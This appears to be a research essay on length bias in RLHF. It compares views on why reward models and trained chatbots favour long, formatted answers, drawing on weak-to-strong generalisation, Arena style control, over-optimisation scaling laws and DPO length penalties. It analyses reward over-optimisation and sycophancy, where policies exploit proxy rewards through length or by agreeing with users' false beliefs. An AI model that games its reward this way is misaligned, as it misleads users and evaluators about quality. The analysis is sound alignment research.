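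| Short answer against a longer one with polished padding | Shorter | Often the longer | Longer |
| Short answer against one that prints the same paragraph five times | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| Two equally long answers, one with a confident false claim that raters won't check | The accurate one | Often the false one | Neither |

Testing a reward model on obvious repetition, rather than polished padding, can show whether it tracks approval or length, since most raters would reject the repetition. A model that prefers the repetitive response is a problem for both sides of the debate. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the best predictor of ratings, and length is a poor predictor. Heavy reliance on length would mean that training had stopped before the model came to rely on quality or approval, or that something had kept it from using either concept.

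### Small models as teachers of large ones

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether flawed labels can draw out a better concept than the labels contain. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To set a ceiling, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

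The models came from the GPT-4 family and covered seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, plus chess puzzles and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students nearly always beat their teachers. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. With an extra loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

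Some results favour reuse. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them and were likewise trained to. The concept also seems to be partly present before fine-tuning. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on the pretrained network's final activations with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. So fine-tuning on flawed labels made the right answer easier to read from the activations, even though the network's own outputs were less accurate than the probe.

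The effect depends on not training too far. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels would copy its teacher exactly and recover nothing. In the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before training had gone through the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked added about 5 percentage points to the share recovered, but this isn't a usable method because finding the peak requires the correct labels. The student seems to have learned quality first and the teacher's errors later, the reverse of the two-feature model, where length came first and quality caught up. This fits Tyre's guess that a network learns the richer concept before the rater's errors. However, the errors here come from a small network, and a student may learn them much less easily than a preference for long answers.

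### Why reward modelling went worse

Burns and colleagues list this as an open question, but one of their experiments bears on it. They first trained the models to predict the text of all the answers in the comparison data, ignoring which ones raters had chosen. This raised the share of the gap recovered by 10–20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the ideal point, students recovered 30–40% of the gap, comparable with the other tasks. Plausibly, the pretrained network represented the quality of a chat answer less prominently than, say, sentiment. But some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the extra training may also have leaked information about what good answers look like.

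The ability to do the language tasks may also have been unusually easy to draw out. Pretraining text contains many questions like the ones in those datasets, and the largest models could often do the tasks from five examples in the prompt. The same may not be true of predicting ChatGPT raters' choices between two answers to the same request.

A more worrying possibility is that the small reward models made mistakes that were easy to copy. In tests with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that student models generalised better when the errors were hard to imitate. If a GPT-2-level reward model relied on response length, its mistakes would be very easy to imitate. This is conjecture, because none of their results isolates the effect of length.

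The scoring also limits what the reward-modelling result can show. The "correct" labels in that task are human choices, so they reflect any taste or bias the raters had for long answers. A student that stopped copying its teacher's errors and judged by quality alone would lose points wherever raters had chosen padding. The 10% therefore measures progress towards rater approval, and a low figure is only indirect evidence about quality.

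### Do reward models carry over to other preference data?

Later work mostly confirms both the basic effect and its limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) found the effect in agents performing interactive tasks, which recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student learn the weak model's mistakes.

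A sharper test for reward models is whether they still work on preference data from other datasets. If preference training mainly connects the score to a general concept of quality, a model trained on one helpfulness dataset should do nearly as well on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to label preference pairs for training students with 8 billion. They tested the students on the original dataset and on others of the same broad kind. With ordinary training, the students came within 1.01 points of the ceiling on average on the original dataset, but fell 6.37 points short on the others. The smaller models' labels accounted for only 1.15 points of that shortfall, so about 5.2 points would have remained even with correct labels.

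That loss counts against the strong form of the reuse view, because a model trained on perfect copies of one group's choices still learned something specific to that dataset, though not necessarily a surface feature. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and labelling instructions, and Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

Their remedy, a penalty for moving the student's hidden states away from those of the pretrained network, gives the view better support. For a Llama student trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3, the penalty raised its lead over the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 1.46 points to 8.19, while stopping training early raised it to 3.80. These gains suggest that the pretrained network already holds something useful for judging answers in general, and that fine-tuning can damage it. They also conflict with the two-feature model,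 in which staying close to the starting point favours length. The conflict isn't complete, because if both datasets reward length, a student could transfer well by keeping that bias. Even with the penalty, a Qwen student trained on the same data stayed 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data.

### What should happen to surface features

If preference training mostly reuses a concept of quality the network already has, a reward model's bias toward length, lists and bold text should fade with better networks, cleaner labels or more data. A network with more thorough pretraining should represent quality more clearly and need fewer preference pairs to rely on it, so larger models should show less of the bias.

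Cleaner labels should help most when the cleaning removes a bias that the raters share. A majority vote of five hurried raters removes random errors, but if all five prefer long answers, the vote keeps that preference. Raters with time to check each claim would supply a different signal, and the bias should shrink much faster.

More data should help at first, because the model can learn from it that quality predicts choices better than length does. Past some point, the model should also learn the habits its raters share. Its reliance on length would then settle at the raters' level, and more pairs from the same raters would not reduce it further. When reliance is above that level, both the reuse view and Yudkowsky's argument predict that more data will lower it. They differ over whether a reward model can end up less biased than its raters, which would require stopping training before it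 learns their habits.

If training reuses the network's existing concept of quality, a good reward model should penalise a hedge only where the evidence is strong enough to make the hedge misleading. If developers remove length from the reward, the score should depend more on quality, whereas under the extractability view it would shift to the next feature that is easy to extract. A probe for quality on the pretrained network should predict raters' choices almost as well as the finished reward model does.

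A result from Wang, Donoway and Murfet fits this view poorly. Their Gemma 2 9B reward model could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it picked the wrong answer more than half the time when that answer had the richer style.

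## The view that people do prefer longer and more structured answers

On the rater-preference view, the 0.23 points that the fully trained two-feature model still gives length are not an error. The view holds that people favour length and structure for good reasons, and that reward models give these features no more weight than people do. One claim could be true without the other. Most of the evidence for the first comes from public leaderboards, where users vote between two chatbots' answers.

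### Why a reader might want the longer answer

Some readers would accept the long exercise answer's 160 extra words to learn about blood pressure, and its bullets help a reader who cares only about sleep find the line about it. Lambert goes further in the Manning edition of the RLHF textbook, calling style "a never-ending source of human value". Lambert attributes the Llama 3 chat models' very good scores with voters to their more entertaining personality, and argues that RLHF gives users something of value even if it only makes a chatbot more fun.

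People's ratings also partly follow what they say they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the priorities people stated in a survey with their ratings of AI answers. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although it was not in the survey. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail at some point and 12% praised brevity. Those who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight when rating, which is hard to explain if length sways people only through inattention. The link is loose, however, since requests within the same conversation had no detectable association with the weight on length.

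### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is a website where a user enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models, but it gives each chatbot a single score instead of scoring each answer.

A chatbot could earn a high score by being right more often or by writing in a style that voters like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group behind the site, tries to separate the two in three steps. It first counts four things in each answer: tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text. It then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Finally, it adds these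 differences to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where β is a chatbot's score, each z is a scaled relative difference and each γ is a coefficient for that feature. One logistic regression fits all the β and γ values to the votes. A chatbot's new score is an estimate of how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a follow-up from April 2025, added the number of emoji and the answer's tone, which a language model sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. The coefficients for the countable features were:

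| Feature | Length only (2024) | Formatting only (2024) | Both (2024) | Both, plus emoji and tone (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | – | −0.004 |

These numbers are log-odds per unit of scaled relative difference, so 0.249 is not points per token or leaderboard points. LMSYS says it normalizes the relative difference but doesn't define "normalize". If this means no further scaling, the exercise answers of 23 and 183 words differ by 0.78, and length raises the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match to about 55%. That chance could not exceed about 56% even against an almost empty answer. If it means dividing by the standard deviation, a gap of one standard deviation gives 56% and larger gaps give more.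 On the usual leaderboard scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, 0.249 is about 43 points.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists is hard to separate from a preference for longer answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 French-language votes across 116 models, likewise finds that many of the associations with formatting, length and language overlap. Votes alone are little evidence that people strongly prefer lists and bold text in themselves.

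Small coefficients can still change the rankings on a leaderboard where many models have close scores. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The post says that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but in its table the model ranks sixth with and without the controls and gains one place on hard prompts. In the 2025 analysis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

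Tone matters less in the regression than in the raw votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but their coefficients, 0.029 and −0.026, differ by only 0.054. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the tone classes, so the win rate and the coefficient gap aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the raw advantage probably comes from the length of very positive answers or from the models that write them. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. This fits the rater-preference view, since those users were rewarding the tone they had requested.

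### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a model tuned to appeal to voters, on the LMArena leaderboard. It reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the public release of Maverick noticed that it did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard.

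LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Meta replied that it tries out many variants and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which cites The Verge. AiNews reports that LMArena then scored the unmodified Maverick, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

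According to the rater-preference view, the experimental version was better at conversation, and its rank was accurate. The Decoder (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoji. The emoji probably had little effect by themselves, since their coefficient is close to zero, so length and enthusiasm are likelier causes of the rank. But the two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap in rank doesn't measure the effect of style alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on the site. A developer who tests several variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as from voters' tastes.

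### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with a more natural setting. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a chat application that sometimes shows registered users a second model's answer beside the answer from the model they are using. Users pick one, or mark both as good or both as bad. Most prompts are conversational, while 12.4% involve coding and 4.0% involve reasoning. Open questions, such as the report's example "What are the benefits of exercise?", are among the most common types.

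An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The remaining votes were presumably ties. That gap is very large, roughly 1,500 English words. These are also raw win rates, so they partly reflect which models write at length. If the log-odds of winning rose linearly with the gap, 160 extra words would raise an even chance of winning to only about 53%.

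Scale AI's regression controls for differences in tokens, Markdown elements and loading time. Controlling for length lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models write long answers. Controlling for Markdown raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

Users preferred answers that took longer to load, which is some evidence against the view that they reward only what helps them. Scale AI suggests that users associate the wait with more thorough thinking, but allows that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. Claude models that thought for longer had a clear advantage over the ordinary versions only on the harder prompts, which were uncommon. If users take a delay as a sign of effort, they may take length as one too.

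### Length that depends on the question

A careful defender of this view would not claim that people always want more words. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the query. People who write "Explain to me like I'm five" tend to want a fuller answer, whereas someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants the fact. They built a reward model with three heads on one network. One scores quality, one scores length, and the third uses only the prompt to decide how much the length score should count:

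reward = quality + w(prompt) × length.

On WebGPT's comparisons, this model picked the raters' choice 63.2% of the time, against 62.2% for an ordinary reward model. ODIN, which suppresses length for every question alike, reached 57.9%. That is more than four points below the ordinary model, which suggests that length helps predict what WebGPT's raters chose. The one-point gain from adapting to the prompt is much weaker evidence.

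The paper's separate results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data are also weaker evidence than the names suggest, because Bu and colleagues split the test pairs by whether raters had chosen the longer answer and did not classify the questions. On pairs where the shorter answer won, their model erred 47% of the time and the ordinary one 64%. Where the longer answer won, the error rates were 30% and 19%. Any model that relied less on length would show this pattern, whether or not it distinguished the questions that call for detail. A test on questions about cooking, baking, academia and law is more relevant. Human ratings correlated with length more strongly in some of these topics than in others, and the model's reliance on length followed these differences more closely than the rival models' did.

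Arena similarly found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, according to an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena therefore made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

If readers value longer answers for the information in them, the value of length should also level off. In an answer about exercise, for example, a fifth benefit is worth less to most readers than a second. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a flexible curve to the scores of ordinary reward models. The reward rose steadily with length for short answers, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped for the longest. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole curve as bias to remove, but readers who value information would produce a similar curve.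 The curve could also flatten because the training data contained few very long answers.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu and colleagues (2024) split an answer's chance of winning into "desirability", which covers properties such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. They found that length affects verdicts through information mass. The judges were language models, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

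### What a coefficient on length can mean

Suppose voters ignore length. In half of all pairs, the longer answer names one more true benefit of exercise, and voters choose it 75% of the time. In the other half, the two answers name the same benefits, and voters split evenly. The longer answer then wins 62.5% of all pairs. A regression that includes length (coded +1 or −1) but not the number of benefits gives length a coefficient of ln(0.625/0.375), or 0.51. If voters instead ignored the benefits and picked the longer answer 62.5% of the time, the regression would give length the same coefficient.

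If someone padded an answer without adding content, the padded answer would win half the time with the first group of voters and 62.5% of the time with the second. Style control would remove a bias from the second group's votes, but with the first group it would take away credit that a chatbot had earned by naming more benefits.

Arena's regression avoids part of this problem because the β terms control for any advantage that one chatbot has over another in every conversation, though not for variation between conversations. A chatbot may write more when it has more to say, and the length coefficient then includes the value of the extra content. LMSYS acknowledges this in its post, giving the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and says it plans to run randomised trials. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 coefficients come from such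 trials, so they show how strongly length is correlated with votes but not how much it affects them.

The leaderboards therefore can't rule out the benign reading, but studies that measure quality separately count against it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares answers to clinical questions. The winning answers were systematically longer, and preference scores fell as scores on safety-critical criteria rose. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Scoring accuracy separately from the other criteria improved ratings by language models but did not significantly improve those by crowd workers, possibly because crowd workers cannot easily check the facts.

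Quick votes are also affected by things that nobody would defend on reflection, such as an answer's position on the screen. When Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term to the regression to correct for this. Giving people more time may reduce such effects, but it does not remove the link with length. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues fitted to WebGPT's ten-minute judgements still drove the policy to write longer answers.

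The claim that reward models accurately reflect their raters' preferences has some direct support. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its own votes to score new chatbots before enough people had voted on them. For chatbots released after the end of April 2026, the model's ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. This is strong evidence that the model captures what voters like on average, but weaker evidence that it values length as they do. A ranking averages over many answers, so a model that slightly overvalued long ones could still put most chatbots in the right order. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues undervalued shortened summaries, which is evidence against the claim.

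### Predictions about reward models and their raters

If reward models simply learn what raters like, they should favour longer answers as often as their raters do. This should hold when an answer is rewritten to change only its length, and both raters and models should rate obviously repetitive answers lower. More training data should bring a model's reliance on length closer to that of its raters, whether that is high or low. Network size should make little difference once the network is large enough to fit the raters' choices.

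On this view, the weight a reward model gives to length should vary with the raters and the questions. A model trained on raters who ask for brevity should reward brevity, and one trained on quick factual queries should reward length less than one trained on requests for explanation. Similarly, if only a few comparison pairs contain lists or bold text, the model should learn only a weak preference for them, in proportion to how often raters chose them. It should also penalise hedging as much as its raters do, even when the hedge is accurate.

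If people do prefer longer answers, a reward model corrected for length should predict raters' choices less well, as ODIN did in the comparison by Bu and colleagues, and users should like the resulting chatbot less. If users like it just as well or better, the original reward model overvalued length. When a policy is trained on a reward model that reflects raters' preferences, its answers should also stop getting longer at about the point where extra length stops helping readers. If they keep getting longer after that, either the reward model doesn't match its raters' preferences or training has pushed the policy towards answers unlike any the raters compared.

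## The view that optimisation enlarges a small preference

On the amplification view, most of the lengthening occurs because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including new kinds of answers that raters never compared. Even a reward model that matched its raters' preferences exactly could lead to a policy that writes far longer answers than any they saw.

### From a slope to a shift in length

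Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β). Suppose that the starting model's answers to a prompt have roughly normally distributed lengths, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the reward rises by γ points per extra token and that nothing else in the reward is related to length. The trained policy then writes an answer of length ℓ with a probability proportional to

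e^(−(ℓ − μ)²/(2σ²)) · e^(γℓ/β).

Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of μ + γσ²/β, so training lengthens the average answer by γσ²/β tokens.

With γ at 0.01, σ at 30 and β at 0.1, the shift is 0.01 × 900 / 0.1, or 90 tokens. That is three standard deviations, and the starting model would write a response that long about once in 740 attempts. Halving β doubles the shift to 180 tokens. The 90-token shift produces a KL divergence of 4.5 units, well below the 14 and 18 units that separated the final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues from their starting model.

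This shift comes from a small slope. Ten extra tokens add 0.1 points, which raises an even chance of winning to 52.5%. If raters with this slope compared random pairs of the starting model's answers, the longer answer would win 58% of the time, within the 56–63% range that Singhal and colleagues found. The chosen answer would be longer than the rejected one by roughly γσ² on average, or about nine tokens. The shift is about this gap divided by β, so training at β = 0.1 makes it about ten times as large as the gap.

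None of this is a fault if each extra token really is worth 0.01 points to readers, but it becomes a problem when the value of length levels off. Suppose that value rises by 0.01 points per token at the average length, peaks 40 tokens later and then falls along the same parabola. An answer 90 tokens longer than average is then worth 0.11 points less than an average one. A policy trained on the true curve would lengthen its answers by only 28 tokens. The harm occurs only if the reward model misses this curvature, which lies mostly beyond the lengths raters saw. Some reward models do capture part of it, since the curves Zhao and colleagues fitted flattened for longer answers.

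### Twice the length from a four-token gap

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from DPO. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. In both datasets the chosen answers were barely longer than the rejected ones. The last three columns divide the gap by the three values of β that they used:

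| Dataset | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Gap | Predicted shift, β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | 3.9 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |

The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers. The formula therefore predicts the direction and rough size of the increase, but it can't be much more accurate than that because the dialogue lengths have a standard deviation of 74 tokens and are far from normally distributed. DPO doesn't always lengthen answers this much. In three other settings, Singhal and colleagues found that the average answer grew from 59 to 68 tokens, from 203 to 248 and from 100 to 164.

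Park and colleagues then built a length penalty into DPO. They subtracted α points per token from the reward, worked out the best policy for that reward, and rearranged the result as DPO does. The new loss is

−log σ(β · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected)).

The added term makes the policy learn more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen. At the start of training the other terms are zero. With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer already has a predicted probability of 0.73, so its gradient is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the gradient is 0.73.

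GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Penalised models trained at a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. The penalty therefore mainly lets a developer use a smaller β, and so optimise harder, without making answers longer. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so it may undervalue the shorter ones.

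In a run at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked there, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The penalised run improved steadily for two passes and ended with a higher win rate, with under 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the length of the ordinary run. The extractability view predicts this order of learning.

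### Slopes that the data do not contain

Multiplying a small slope can't be the whole explanation for Park's results. The summaries' gap of 2.7 tokens and standard deviation of about 14 imply a slope of roughly 0.015 points per token. A penalty of 0.05 should have more than cancelled it and shortened the summaries, yet the penalised model still wrote slightly longer ones than the starting model. (The slope for any one post may be steeper than this estimate, because lengths vary less within a post than across posts.)

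Park and colleagues measured how DPO's implicit reward, β · log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)], varied with length. It had little or no relation to length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. Part of this increase could arise because the policy's answers vary widely in length, and a feature explains more variance when it varies more. But under a strong length penalty, the relation was negative on the data and still positive on the policy's answers, which a single linear relation cannot explain. The policy seems to have extrapolated beyond the data, so that its implicit reward favoured length most among answers of a kind that no rater had compared.

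Later findings are consistent with this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reanalyses the penalised models and finds that length still explains 19–37% of the variance on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 settings. It also cites an experiment that searched harder for a DPO policy's most probable answers by tracking several partial answers at once. With more than five, the summaries became much longer. The policy itself was unchanged, so the search alone must have exposed the preference for length.

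A rival explanation is that the DPO loss itself favours long answers. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. A long answer's probability is tiny because it is a product of one factor per token, so they conclude that DPO's updates are strongest when the chosen answer is long. This argument is weaker than it looks, because networks compute log-probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to those are equal in size whatever the answers' lengths. A milder version of the claim may still hold, because a long answer has more tokens whose probabilities training can change. The paper's remedy gives less weight to the longer answer's tokens beyond the length of the shorter one. It cut answers by 10–40% compared with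 DPO and improved benchmark scores, but such a fix would help whether the fault lay in the loss or in the data.

### Reward over-optimisation

Length is one case of over-optimisation, a general pattern in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, which avoided the expense of collecting many human ratings. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

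The gold score first rose and then fell. The gain in gold score followed d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it predicted the result at N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so their evidence suggests that raising the penalty's weight, β, only limits how far the policy moves.

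The gold score can fall only if its relation to the proxy changes as the policy moves away from the training data. Random error in the proxy is not enough. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimisation would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may treat them as better at any length. The example is hypothetical, since they did not measure length in this experiment, but they report in a footnote that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable.

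Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump in DPO and two related methods on the Reddit summaries. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the data and then declined. Adding Park's length penalty did not remove the hump and might have made it worse, so length is only one of the things a policy can over-optimise. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs with a tight KL budget. If optimisation only amplified a small preference, length should matter least when optimisation is weak. Rafailov and colleagues instead suggest, in line with the extractability view, that a policy with limited room to change relies on simpler features.

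*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to these laws. It proves that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with log M, because the comparisons cannot support a larger one. The paper tests this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain of the smallest proxy fitted a √log M curve with an R² of 0.992, although log M fitted almost as well at 0.990. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but only about doubles log M. If the result carries over to human raters, which the paper leaves for future work, collecting more pairs allows very little extra safe optimisation.

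### Training against a language-model judge

Many developers now replace the reward model with a strong language model that grades each answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, compared this with several other rewards. Their own system uses an AI agent to pick a suitable reward model for each question or to write a program that checks the answer. They trained two open models with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat, and recorded the average length of the answers:

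| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B (tokens) | Qwen3-8B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| Agent-chosen rewards, including checking programs | 142 | 986 |
| Rules picked by people, with a reward model for chat | 77 | 693 |
| Skywork reward model built on Llama | 147 | 845 |

Feng and colleagues write that policies trained on the GPT-5 judge gave responses 30% longer than those from policies trained partly on rule-based rewards. Their figures show differences of 43% and 48% against the agent-chosen rewards, and 30% is closer to the increase in length over the untrained models. The judge-trained policies also scored highest on chat, but GPT-5 graded that test too, so the scores don't show whether readers would have wanted the extra text.

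Other comparisons also link the added length to the grader. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a rule that prefers the larger model's output. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO for chat doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a benchmark of hard user requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescales the rewards to discourage needless length improved chat quality at least as much while keeping the average at 1,178 tokens.

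### Why there must be a slope to amplify

In the table above, training against the Skywork reward model shortened both models' answers. Optimisation lengthens text only if the reward rises with length somewhere among the outputs the policy can reach.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a measurable trait more common only if the trait is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers. A similar condition holds for best-of-N. They conclude that optimisation "can amplify but does not create these biases". They tested this on sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. On 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave answers that agreed with the false belief a higher average score than answers that corrected it. Raising N in best-of-N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those prompts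 and less sycophantic on the rest.

By the same reasoning, training should shorten answers when the slope for length is negative. *Cliff* (2026) derives this for GRPO with a reward for correctness, where training favours longer answers exactly when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which trained models on new facts, the rejected answers were often long, and ordinary DPO cut replies to 15 words, compared with 28 for a model without DPO. A variant meant to remove that bias overcorrected, and some answers ran on to the length limit. In one test, 95% of the sentences in answers of more than 1,000 words repeated one or two others.

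*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a KL penalty carries the starting model's habits into the trained model. When the penalty's weight β is 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the starting model writes the long answer 90% of the time and raters prefer the short one 60% of the time, the trained model still writes the long one 86% of the time.

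Amplification complements the other three views because it does not explain where the slope came from. The slope could come from raters' real tastes, their predictable errors, or a feature that was easy to extract. But raters can't be the direct source of a slope at lengths they never saw, so Park's extrapolation result also requires an explanation of how the network generalises.

### Predictions

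If amplification is the main cause, a reward model should favour length only about as much as its raters do, and the large excess should appear in the policy. A chatbot's long answers would then be poor evidence that its reward model had learned the raters' preferences wrongly. With the reward model held fixed, answers should get longer as developers lower the KL penalty coefficient β or raise N in best-of-N sampling, and the increase should be greatest on prompts where the starting model's answers vary most in length.

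A tiny preference for lists or bold text should be enough to make a trained policy use them much more often. Suppose the starting model uses lists in 10% of its answers and the reward model gives them an extra 0.1 points, which corresponds to raters choosing them 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.05, the trained policy uses lists in 45% of its answers. A 0.1-point penalty on hedging would cut hedged answers from 30% to about 5%, so a policy could sound much more certain than its raters wanted. Larger policies should be no worse, since Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores in policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. If developers remove length from the reward, optimisation should shift to other features that still affect the reward, including those correlated with length.

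## Do reward models rely on length more than raters do?

The extractability view predicts that a reward model favours length more than its raters do, while the rater-preference and amplification views predict a rough match. The best-known evidence for this stronger preference in reward models comes from Singhal and colleagues (2023). A 2025 study, which rewrites answers to change one property at a time, provides stronger evidence.

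### Comparing a model with its raters

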